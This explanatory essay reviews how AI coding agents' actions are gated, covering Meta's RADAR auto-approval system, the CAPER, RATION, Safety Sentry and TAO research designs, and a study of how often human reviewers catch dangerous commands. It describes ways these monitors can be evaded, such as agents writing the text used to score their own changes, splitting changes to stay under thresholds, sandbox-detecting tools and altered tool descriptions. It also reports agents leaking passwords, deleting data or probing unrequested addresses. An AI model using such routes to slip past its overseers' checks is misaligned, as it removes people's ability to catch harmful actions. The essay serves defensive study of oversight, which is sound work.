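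Meta uses RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to decide which code changes need human review. A "diff" is Meta's term for a proposed code change, and a change "lands" when it joins the shared codebase. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) write in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the company built RADAR because reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and the researchers attribute more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. The average change that people landed also doubled in length. A falling share of changes got a review within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

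### One change through the funnel

RACER, Meta's agent for routine code maintenance, might delete a function that no other code seems to use. It follows prepared instructions called runbooks, each covering one type of job, such as removing dead code or adding tests. RACER makes the change in a sandbox, runs its checks and submits the result. At the time of the study, it landed about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

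RADAR first checks whether a person or a program wrote the change, and then which kind of program.

| Source of the change | Check on the source | Usual score threshold | Language model reviews each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script with a fixed transformation | Approval of the script | None | No |
| Script that uses a language model | Review of its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook | 60-day record and daily limit | Safest 20%, or 50% if trusted | Yes |
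| Human author | Role, experience and on-call team | Safest 5% | Yes |

Human authors face the strictest threshold, perhaps because a runbook repeats one narrow job while a person might change anything. A person whose change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. A change that also meets stricter criteria needs no human review.

The deletion comes from a runbook, so RADAR checks the runbook's record and whether it has reached its daily limit. RADAR then applies fixed rules that send a change to a person, even if its risk score is low, when it touches open-source code, code covered by SOX (the American financial reporting law), or anything that requires additional reviews.

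If the deletion scores below the threshold, a language model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into predefined categories. Formatting, logging, adding tests and removing dead code count as safe. Bugs, security holes, possible slowdowns and substantial restructuring are risk signals. The model can approve the change only if it places every part in a safe category, finds no risk signal and rates its confidence at least 8 out of 10. If the deleted function checks users' passwords, the change goes to a person, however confident the model is.

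An approved change lands after a configurable delay, during which a human reviewer can still reject it. The delay adds oversight only if someone looks at the change in that time, and Adams and colleagues don't report how long the delay lasts or how often anyone objects.

RADAR leaves open-source code to human reviewers, but in May, PyTorch (2026), a widely used open-source machine-learning project, announced plans for its own version. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the result, GreenLight, lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's own maintainers.

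### What the score predicts

The Diff Risk Score ranks code changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident, a serious fault in a live product. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. The older one was a logistic regression, a formula that combines about a dozen facts such as the number of files changed, the author's experience and whether the same file had been involved in an earlier incident. Its inputs didn't include the code itself, so it might flag a change that only added a comment as risky because of the file's history.

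The newer version is a language model that reads the change's title, test plan and code. Meta fine-tuned it on past changes labeled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they hadn't. The score comes from the probabilities the model gives to the two labels, according to *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues.

Abreu and colleagues tested both versions on 181,052 changes, of which 305, or 0.17%, had caused incidents.

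| Changes held back, riskiest first | Incidents caught by the formula | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

RADAR's thresholds are percentiles of this ranking. P20 lets the 20% of changes ranked safest through to the next check, and P50 lets through the safest half. The model therefore has to rank changes roughly correctly, but its probabilities don't have to be accurate. They probably aren't, because one in six changes in the rebalanced training data had caused an incident, about a hundred times the share in the test data.

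Unlike a threshold derived from costs, a percentile doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. If agents began to write code that was twice as likely to cause incidents, and Meta recalculated the percentiles on the new changes, P50 would still let half of them through.

The risk model can learn only from faults that someone noticed and traced to a code change, so an undiscovered back door counts as a harmless change in its training data. An agent that writes a change may also write the title and test plan that the model uses to score it. The score is therefore better suited to catching accidents than deliberate sabotage, although the language-model review that follows checks for security flaws.

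Meta first used the score to relax its code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when teams had stopped landing changes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that in the winter of 2023 Meta held back only 16% of changes. 42% more changes landed than the year before, and outages fell by 52%. These results are encouraging, but other differences between the two winters may have contributed to them. By August 2025, Meta counted 19 uses for its risk tools.

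### How a source earns a looser threshold

A runbook's changes can land automatically only if, over the previous 60 days, the runbook caused no production incidents and people rejected few of its changes and reverted (undid) few of those that landed. It also needs a minimum number of landed changes. Runbooks with strong records can move from P20 to P50. Meta can permanently bar a runbook that has caused an incident or targets a sensitive area, so two runbooks that make identical changes may get different treatment.

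A clean record is stronger evidence when it covers more changes. A runbook that lands ten changes a day lands 600 in 60 days. If each had a 0.17% chance of causing an incident, as in the 2023 test data, the runbook would still have a 36% chance of a clean record. At 2,000 changes a day, the same risk would produce about 200 incidents over the same period, so a clean record would be strong evidence. But a runbook reaches that volume only after Meta has decided to trust it. Reverts and rejections should expose a poor runbook sooner, as long as they are more common than incidents.

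The record can also become less informative as trust grows. Once most of a runbook's changes land automatically, people mainly see the ones RADAR declined, and they can reject only the changes they look at. Meta could correct for this by also sending people a random sample of the changes RADAR would land automatically. The record can also become outdated when the model behind a runbook changes, and Adams and colleagues mention no reset for this case.

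Daily limits of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook reduce the number of bad changes that land when the trust is misplaced. If a fault takes three days to surface, a runbook could land up to 30 bad changes at the lowest limit and up to 6,000 at the highest.

Each organisation within Meta can also loosen the rules, because it sets its own thresholds according to how much risk it accepts. One has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so far that the risk score effectively no longer blocks any, so the decision depends on the language-model review.

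### One fiftieth of the incidents

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, and it was handling up to 25,000 a day. People reverted its changes at one third the rate of other changes, and its changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that this kind of automation can relieve reviewers without compromising safety.

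Their statistical tests make it implausible that the gaps arose by chance. But RADAR handles changes it has already selected as low-risk, so the gaps would exist even if people had reviewed everything.

The 2023 test data suggest how much selecting safer changes can lower the incident rate. Those changes came from a period when peer review was Meta's normal practice. The language model placed 88.5% of the incidents in the riskier half and 11.5% in the safer half, so the safer half had about one eighth of the riskier half's incident rate. RADAR's other checks screen out more risky changes, which could explain the remaining difference between one eighth and one fiftieth, but this can't be checked from the published figures.

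Selection would also explain why the gap is much wider for incidents than for reverts. Meta trained the score to predict incidents, so choosing low-scoring changes should reduce incidents more than reverts. Someone may still revert a harmless change because they find it unnecessary.

These figures could hide real harm. Suppose that, with human review, the changes RADAR lands would have caused incidents at one hundredth the rate of other changes, and that skipping review doubled their rate. The published ratio would be one fiftieth, the same as if human review made no difference.

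Moving safe changes into RADAR also makes the comparison group look worse. In the test data, about 1 in 590 changes caused an incident, but in the riskier half the rate was 1 in 335. If RADAR handled the whole safer half, the incident rate for "other changes" would rise by three quarters even though the code was the same.

The denominator is also a problem. Adams and colleagues give both rates as shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 it didn't land. If they counted incidents and reverts only from the changes it did land, dividing by those changes would raise one fiftieth to about one thirty-first, and one third to just over a half.

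The best evidence in RADAR's favour is a footnote reporting that experts reviewed all the production incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the experts had to imagine a review that never happened. Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents, but if other changes still cause them at about the 2023 rate, one fiftieth of that rate would be roughly 18 incidents among the 535,290 reviewed changes. Even if the experts were right about all 18, the true share that reviewers could prevent might be as high as 15%, which would still be a small number of incidents.

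Incidents and reverts also don't measure everything review is meant to do. Developers may fix a bug without declaring an incident, and colleagues who no longer read each other's changes learn less about the code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge both points. They consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable so far but think this could change as RADAR covers more code.

Incidents across Meta rose over roughly the same period. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026) describes internal data suggesting that agents weren't delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for. *Becsődölt a nagy Zuckerberg-terv* (Világgazdaság, 2026), a Hungarian newspaper's summary of the same Reuters investigation, reports that the number of AI-assisted code changes rose 220% in a year, while the number of new or improved features that reached users rose only 36%. It also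 reports that major incidents rose 40% and that staff spent 70% more time fixing faults. These figures don't separate RADAR's changes from the rest, so they aren't evidence that RADAR caused the rise in incidents.

### The threshold change and the time saved

Meta relaxed the score threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say this increased approvals without making the code less safe. But they give no approval rate from before the change and run no statistical test on the comparison. They also don't say which sources the new threshold applied to, and other rules may have changed at the same time.

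The paper's safety figures for this comparison are the same one third and one fiftieth, which combine changes from before and after the threshold moved. Suppose RADAR reviewed 400,000 changes under the old threshold, with 4 incidents, and 135,000 under the new one, also with 4. The incident rate would have nearly tripled, but the combined figure of 8 incidents in 535,000 changes would not show the increase.

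The claim about speed is also hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%, and they don't explain the calculation. They may mean that human-reviewed changes take 4.3 times as long, a reduction of about 77%, or 3.3 times as long, a reduction of about 70%. They also report a 35% reduction in the median time a change spends waiting for and undergoing review.

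*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a similar scheme at the software company Vercel, where average merge time fell 62%, from 29 hours to 10.9. Intercom, a customer-service software company, automatically approves over 19% of changes with no human reviewer, according to its *AI is approving our pull requests*. These are all companies' accounts of their own systems.

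### A better test

Random assignment would remove the selection problem. Meta could take changes that score between the 45th and 55th percentiles, make a random half eligible for automatic landing and send the other half to human reviewers. Both halves would contain a similar mix of sources, tasks and risks, so a clear difference in later incidents would be due to how the changes were reviewed.

Meta would have to count every change in its assigned half, including those that the language model rejected and passed to a person. Dropping the rejected changes would again leave only the safer ones in the automatic half.

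Paraspatki and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Meta on more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%. For a random subset, they recommended an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to land the change without the right approval. This increased the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold by 9.56% and added only 0.45% to reviewing time. The main results concerned reviewers' behaviour and the risk score, which can be measured with far fewer changes than incidents can.

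A trial that counts incidents would have to be much larger. Suppose 1 in 2,600 changes causes an incident when people review them, the average rate for the safer half of the test data, and skipping review doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 61,000 changes with review and as many without it. If a tenth of RADAR's 25,000 changes a day fell within the band, that would take about seven weeks. With an incident rate of 1 in 30,000, closer to RADAR's overall record, the trial would need about 1.4 million changes in total, more than twice as many as RADAR had reviewed.

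This is a good reason to run the trial near the threshold, where incidents should be more common than among the safest changes. The result would also help decide whether to move the threshold again. Counting reverts and the defects that human reviewers find would give earlier answers.

Meta could start by using data it already has to test whether human review prevents incidents. A change at the 49th percentile carries almost the same risk as one at the 51st, but under a P50 threshold only the first is eligible to skip human review. If review prevents incidents, the incident rate should be higher just below the threshold than just above it. The comparison would have to use changes from sources with the same threshold, and it would fail if authors or agents learned to score below the threshold, for example by splitting a large change into several small ones.

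A trial that randomly assigns individual changes could also underestimate RADAR's benefits. Reviewers with fewer routine changes to read may examine the risky ones more carefully, which would help both halves of the trial equally. To measure that effect, Meta would have to randomly assign some teams to use RADAR and others to review every change themselves.

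## Research designs that route by consequence, budget or missing authority

Few operators have records of past harm as good as Meta's. Four research designs try signals that don't require such records: what a command does when it runs, how much the agent has done so far, whether it lacks information or permission it needs, and how risky a group of AI reviewers considers the case.

To compare these designs, suppose an agent at an online shop runs a script, refund.py, that pays 20 back to a customer. The script might also do something else, the refund might be one of 500 mistaken ones, the person who requested it might have no authority to do so, or the agent might have picked the wrong one of two customers with the same name. The command can look the same in all of these cases.

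### Judging a command by its effects

*Shall We Approve?* introduces CAPER, which runs a coding agent's command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result. The text of a command often doesn't reveal its effects. For example, "make clean" deletes whatever the project's build file lists. That may be only compiled files in one project, but the source code and its history in another.

The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command and withholds the output from the agent. As the command runs, CAPER records which files it reads and changes, which processes it starts and which connections it attempts. CAPER condenses this record into a report, typically under 1 KB, that lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys.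 For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.

A language model then reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. If it allows the command, CAPER keeps all the changes, deletes the snapshot and gives the agent the output. If it blocks the command, CAPER undoes all the changes by discarding the altered container and starting a new one from the snapshot, then tells the agent why.

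The study used two sets of tests, SABER and YoloFS-Ext. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can end in harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. The danger comes from planted instructions, the agent's own mistakes, or a request that is unsafe given the state of the project. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin's command is always a false alarm.

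The study compared CAPER with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode, and with no approval. All runs below used the same agent model.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its file changes | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
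| Four other text-based checkers | 15.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |

The twins show in practice the limit described earlier, that no gate can separate harmful from harmless actions if its signal is the same for both. Auto mode blocked the tool's command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the twins. Another checker blocked it in 8.8% of each. CAPER blocked it in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the twins.

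Predicting a command's effects doesn't work as well as running it. When the study replaced the report with a model's prediction, based on the command and the files it refers to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, because the predicting model couldn't read the code.

CAPER's low false-alarm rate on the twins didn't carry over to SABER, where it blocked 23.7% of commands and at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. Many of those blocks were presumably right, because SABER is full of traps. But the agent safely completed only 48.6% of SABER tasks with CAPER, compared with 57.4% without approval. The reported rate of "safe outcomes" stayed level, but it also includes tasks the agent declined or paused. With CAPER, about a quarter of tasks ended with no harm, no result and no refusal, up from about one in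 seven without approval.

Most of the harm that remained on SABER was easy to observe. With CAPER, harm from code tampering fell from 16.7% of tasks to 2.6%, but harm from data destruction fell only from 27.3% to 14.3%. A report can show that a command deleted a table, but the approver still has to judge whether the user wanted the deletion, and some users ask for deletions they would regret.

### What a rollback can undo

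Restoring the snapshot reverts only the container's files. It can't undo a network request or a change on a remote server, and the study also counts processes that the command starts as effects that escape the restore. CAPER therefore turns off the network and reports each attempted connection, with its destination and the files the same process had already read.

This makes the refund script safe to inspect but also prevents the refund, because the tested version runs an allowed command exactly once, with no network. For real use, the study suggests sending outgoing traffic to a recording program that answers with placeholders. The script would then have to run again to make the real payment, and it could behave differently the second time. Downloads from approved sources are less of a problem, because anything downloaded stays in the container and a rollback removes it.

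The comparison with YoloFS shows that being able to undo a change isn't enough to prevent harm. YoloFS lists the file changes after each command, but only the agent that proposed the command checks them and decides whether to reverse them. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

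In the cost model from earlier, d is the share of the loss that monitoring averts. It depends on how often the monitor detects harm in time and how much of the damage can then be repaired. If the monitor detects 84.3% of harmful commands, as CAPER did on YoloFS-Ext, and a rollback repairs everything, d is about 0.84. With the same costs as before, monitoring is then the best choice up to about a 3% chance of harm. For a payment that nobody can recall, d is zero and monitoring is never worth its cost. Reversibility therefore justifies lighter review only if a person or an automated check examines the result while the action can still be undone.

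CAPER leaves very little time to undo a command, because it deletes the snapshot as soon as it allows the command. A script that does no harm when first run but deletes files a week later would pass, with no snapshot left to restore. Keeping snapshots longer might help without using much storage, since the typical snapshot added only 407 bytes.

The study's stated limitations include delayed harm, tools that detect the sandbox, text planted in the report to mislead the approver, and harmful changes split across several harmless-looking commands. Neither set of tests includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER. CAPER also checks only shell commands, so it doesn't examine a harmful file edit unless a later command runs the edited code. Each system attempted each task only once. The researchers corrected SABER's scoring rules before using them, but the correction doesn't explain CAPER's lead, because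 its harm rate under the original rules was 9.0%, compared with 16.0% for the next-best system.

### Keeping a running total

Judging commands one at a time misses harm that accumulates, as in the earlier example of 500 mistaken refunds. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that adds up what an agent does during a task and compares the totals with limits. The idea of an explicit risk allowance goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, but few organisations adopted it. Du and colleagues argue that such an allowance suits agents better than people, because agents act at machine speed and don't fear punishment.

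RATION takes some limits from the user's request and others from past runs of similar tasks.

| What the rule limits | Source of the limit | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed values, such as an email's recipient | User's request | RATION blocks the call |
| Amount in one call | User's request | RATION blocks the call |
| Total amount or number of calls | User's request | RATION blocks the call |
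| Which tools the agent may use | Past runs | RATION blocks the call |
| All tool calls, calls that change data or contact someone, and tokens used | Past runs | RATION holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider |

A language model turns the request into rules before the task starts. Ordinary code then enforces those rules, so a planted instruction can't override them.

Suppose the shop's manager writes, "Refund everyone we charged twice yesterday, at most 50 each and 1,000 in total." The agent misreads the list of charges and starts to issue 500 refunds of 20. Each is below 50, so a limit on single refunds would let all of them through, for a loss of 10,000. RATION blocks the 51st refund because it would bring the running total to 1,020.

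| Refund | Amount | Total if paid | Limit per refund | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 20 | Passes | Passes |
| 50th | 20 | 1,000 | Passes | Passes |
| 51st | 20 | 1,020 | Passes | Blocked |

The block limits the loss to a tenth of what it would have been. It isn't evidence that the refunds are wrong, because 51 correct refunds would also trigger it. Like the action budgets described earlier, it needs no estimate of the chance of harm.

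If the manager names no limit, the protection is much weaker. The remaining limits count calls and tokens, so a refund of 10,000 counts the same as a refund of 20. RATION sets each of these limits at the 95th percentile of past runs and raises it by half each time an agent exceeds it. With a limit of 30 calls that change something, RATION would hold the agent's 31st refund, then the 46th, the 68th, the 102nd, the 152nd, the 228th and the 342nd. An agent that is sure of its misreading could reconsider all seven times and still issue all 500 refunds. Du and colleagues note that an operator could send such calls to the user instead.

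Setting the limits at the 95th percentile also produces false alarms. If new tasks resemble old ones, about 5% of harmless runs will exceed each limit, and between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one of the three. That rate is acceptable because a hold only makes the agent think again, but it would be less acceptable if every hold went to a person.

Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection on four benchmarks and compared it with 13 other defences. The largest benchmark, DTap, covers 14 fields of work in more than 50 simulated environments. The agents used GPT-5.4 on DTap and GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks. A fair share of attacks still succeed against both models.

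| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, no defence | With RATION | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | With RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

Several defences stopped more attacks on DTap or AgentDyn but made the agent much less useful. One that restricts the agent's tools cut the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 29.0% of harmless tasks.

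Most of RATION's benefit comes from controls other than running totals. On AgentDyn, the user's rules for single calls cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding the user's totals lowered the rate to 9.1%, then the list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9%, and the limits from past runs to 1.4%. The user's totals and the limits from past runs, the two controls that use running totals, therefore account for about a third of the improvement. In DTap's telecom tasks they account for about 7%, and the limits from past runs stopped no additional attacks.

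This makes sense for prompt injection, where one email to the wrong address is often enough for an attack to succeed. RATION cut the share of successful attacks from 40.6% to 4.0% on DTap's customer service tasks, but only from 48.5% to 39.4% on the medical tasks. One likely reason is that an attacker can make the agent write a wrong diagnosis without any extra call or new recipient.

RATION relies on the user's request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy. When attackers optimised their text against it in the telecom tasks, their success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mostly through altered tool descriptions. A check that restored the original descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2%. Du and colleagues also tested RATION on agents that met ordinary web errors with no attacker involved. After a "page not found" error, 83.3% of undefended runs took an unsafe action, such as probing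 addresses the user hadn't mentioned, compared with none of the runs using RATION. This result is closer to the refund problem, but it covers only two kinds of error, and Du and colleagues call RATION a proof of concept.

### Asking when something is missing

Sometimes the problem is that the agent doesn't know enough to act, rather than the action's effect or amount. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small guard model to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. They argue that using only two labels, safe and unsafe, conflates actions that are harmful in themselves with actions that are fine if the user wants them.

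Their labelling guide gives five reasons to ask:

- A necessary detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment.
- The authority is unclear, for example because someone passed the request on second-hand.
- The target is ambiguous, as with two customers of the same name.
- The action assumes something nobody has checked, such as that a complaint is already settled.
- The action is irreversible and has a large impact, even if the user appears to have authorised it.

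The guard refuses data theft, tampering with audit records, credential theft, harassment and attempts to disable a service, whoever asks for them. It can execute plain reads and small, contained changes.

For each action, the guard gives a probability to each of the three decisions. If "refuse" has the highest probability, the action stops. Otherwise the guard ignores the probability of refusing and computes:

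q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

The action runs if q is at least a threshold τ. Otherwise, the guard asks the user. An operator can make the guard more cautious by raising τ, without retraining it. Suppose the guard assigns a refund probabilities of 60% for execute, 25% for ask and 15% for refuse. Then q is about 0.71, so the refund runs at a threshold of 0.68 but goes to the user at 0.78. The researchers' balanced settings were 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

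The rule can run an action that the guard was almost as likely to refuse. If the probabilities are 41% for execute, 19% for ask and 40% for refuse, q is 0.68 and the action runs at that setting. Sending an action to the user whenever the probability of refusing is more than a few percent would prevent this, but the user would have to answer more questions.

Chen and colleagues built 9,203 records of single actions, about half from eight real office applications that they ran themselves and the rest from five public benchmarks. They kept 1,436 for testing. Two language models labelled every record, and the researchers settled disagreements between the models and checked the whole test set. They held back a ninth application, an email system, to test the guard on unfamiliar software.

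| | Correct decisions | Harmless actions that led to a question | Actions that needed a question but ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, most accurate of 18 baselines | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Safety Sentry on the new email system | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on the new email system | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

Safety Sentry led by a wide margin in the first test partly because it had trained on 7,767 records labelled with the same guide, while the baselines had trained on none. Its lead shrank to under five points in the email test, which is a fairer comparison.

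In the test, 34% of the actions needed a question. On a normal day far fewer would, so needless questions would make up a larger share of all questions. If 100 of 10,000 actions need a question and the other 9,900 are harmless, a 5.1% rate of needless questions produces about 500 of them and no more than 95 useful ones. The email system's rate would produce more than 1,600 needless questions.

The guard can also consider a user's preferences, such as a standing permission for small refunds. In pairs of records where a note about such a preference changes the right answer, the guard chose correctly 87.0% of the time with the note, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. But when the researchers added contradictory or expired notes, the share of actions that ran without a necessary question rose from 5.7% to 12.0%.

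Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only office work and that operators have to find a suitable threshold by trial and error. The guard also depends on what the agent has already looked up. It can detect an ambiguous target if the agent searched for "Anna Berg" and found two customers, but not if the agent went straight to one account number, because the record then contains no sign of the second Anna Berg.

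### High confidence and high stakes

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (TAO), by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), relies on reviewers' own assessments rather than on an identifiable missing detail. The system imitates a hospital hierarchy, with language models playing nurses, doctors and specialists in three tiers. Each reviewer rates a case's risk from low to critical, gives its confidence in that rating as a number from 0 to 1, explains its reasoning and recommends whether to escalate.

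A case can move up a tier if any reviewer recommends it or if the tier agrees on it. The next tier may accept the case or send it back with comments. Under certain conditions, TAO requests input from a human clinician. At the end, another model combines all the opinions into a final assessment.

Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers often asked for a human even when they were highly confident. In most of the requests made with more than 90% confidence, the reviewer had rated the case as high or critical risk.

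This makes sense because the number expresses confidence in the risk rating. A reviewer that is 95% sure a combination of drugs could kill the patient should call a doctor. A rule that escalates to a person only when confidence is below 90% would let that case through, yet send the doctor a rash that the reviewer is 70% sure is harmless. Designers therefore need to know what the agent is confident about before they use a confidence figure.

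Whether an agent should ask a person before acting depends on the stakes as well as on how confident it is that the action is right. If asking costs 10, an agent that is 95% sure should issue a refund of 20 without asking, because the expected loss is only 1, but it should ask before issuing a refund of 10,000, because the expected loss is 500. A single confidence cutoff for all actions would therefore conflict with the rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju described earlier.

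The finding describes how TAO behaves but doesn't establish that it behaves well. The same models supplied both the risk ratings and the confidence figures, so a case they wrongly rated as low risk would not stand out. The finding supports using risk as a separate reason to escalate, but not trusting the models' estimate of that risk.

Kim and colleagues tested TAO on five sets of healthcare questions and compared it with ten other methods, from a single model to groups of models that debate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 62.0% of TAO's medical triage decisions were in line with the target values, compared with 57.1% for the next-best methods. TAO led by four points on a set of adversarial medical prompts and by about one point on two other sets, where the lead was within the variation between runs. The result on MedSafetyBench, a set of 450 unsafe requests, is hard to use because the paper describes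 lower scores as safer but marks TAO's score, the highest, as the best. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised TAO's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

The most useful result for tiered oversight may be that the strongest models belong in the first tier. Removing that tier's reviewers did the most damage, and putting the most capable models there worked nearly as well as using them everywhere. Putting the weakest models first was less safe. As with auto mode's fast filter, later tiers can't catch a serious case that the first one fails to pass on. Many designs instead begin with the cheapest check, which is reasonable only if that check rarely misses anything serious.

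TAO chooses its reviewers at the start and can't bring in another kind of expert when a case turns out to be difficult. It also judges answers to written cases, so these results don't show how well it would control an agent that orders drugs or changes records.

### One refund and four signals

The four studies measure different things (harmed tasks, successful attacks, agreement with labels and answer quality), so their percentages can't be used to rank the signals. Applying each signal to the refund gives a better comparison. The entries below follow from how each signal works and aren't test results.

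| What is wrong with the refund | Observed effects | Running total | Missing information | Low stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script also deletes order records | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the agent has read the script | Misses it |
| It is one of 500 mistaken refunds | Misses it | Catches it once the total passes the limit | Misses it | Catches it only if the agent doubts its reading of the list |
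| The person who asked has no authority | Misses it, unless the conversation reveals it | Misses it | Catches it if the request shows who gave permission | Misses it |
| It goes to the wrong Anna Berg | Misses it | Misses it, unless the request names the account | Catches it if the agent's search found both | Catches it if the agent knows it is guessing |
| A planted instruction sends it to a thief | Misses it if the payment service is the usual one | Catches it if the request names the payee | May catch it if the planted text is in the record | Misses it |

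Stated confidence is the weakest of the four because it catches only mistakes the agent already suspects. The other three mostly catch different mistakes, so there is good reason to combine them. Because a payment can't be rolled back, a gate would have to check authority and totals before the refund goes out. It could use a trial run to find out what else the script does to local files.

A confident agent that misreads the refund policy once, for the right customer and at the right person's request, gets past all of these checks. A mistaken refund of 20 is tolerable. One of 10,000 can be caught only by its size, through a limit on single payments or a rule that large irreversible actions always need a person's approval. Suppose the shop sets a limit of 100 per refund and 1,000 per task. A mistaken agent can then lose at most 1,000 in one task, but 10,000 over ten tasks, because RATION resets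 its count for each task. To prevent that, the shop would also need a limit on the total across tasks.

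## How well people review the actions sent to them

Sending every large, irreversible action to a person helps only if that person notices the bad ones. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The earlier cost comparison was based on a reviewer who stops 90% of the harm, and tiered designs rely on people reviewing well once a gate has removed most of the routine cases.

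### One dangerous command per session

For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to answer an agent's permission prompts in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. Auto mode's classifier also evaluated the same commands.

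| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier stopped 89% of the commands. Having a person check the commands it allowed would have raised the total only to 89.6%. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

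Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports the idea that people review better when they see fewer cases, but even the fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Part of the drop may also come from which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who approve without reading get there sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random.

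The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers' own code was not at risk, and a developer who could lose a week's work may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the study. The study also tested only one kind of lapse, missing a single dangerous command among routine ones. A reviewer with a short queue of suspicious cases and time to investigate them might do much better.

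A reviewer who takes less time can stop less of the harm and still be worth asking. When an action can't be undone, monitoring averts no harm. With the earlier losses of 10,000 for harm, 50 for a wrong block and 10 for asking, a reviewer is most useful for such an action when the chance of harm is about 0.5%, because running and blocking it then both have an expected loss of about 50. If the reviewer stops a share r of the harm, asking has an expected loss of 10 + (1 − r) × 50, which is below 50 only if r exceeds 20%. The testers stopped less than that. But careless reviews are also quick, and if the loss from asking is 2 instead of 10, r only has to exceed 4%.

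### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Carelessness alone does not explain this difference, because careless users would approve the plans too.

A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a prompt shows a command whose effects the user must work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

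Plans and approval prompts also differ in timing. A plan usually arrives before the work begins, when the user is thinking about the task and a rejection causes little disruption. A prompt interrupts work already under way. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. Designers should therefore be cautious about treating past approvals as a track record, because a log doesn't show whether the user considered each action or approved it by reflex.

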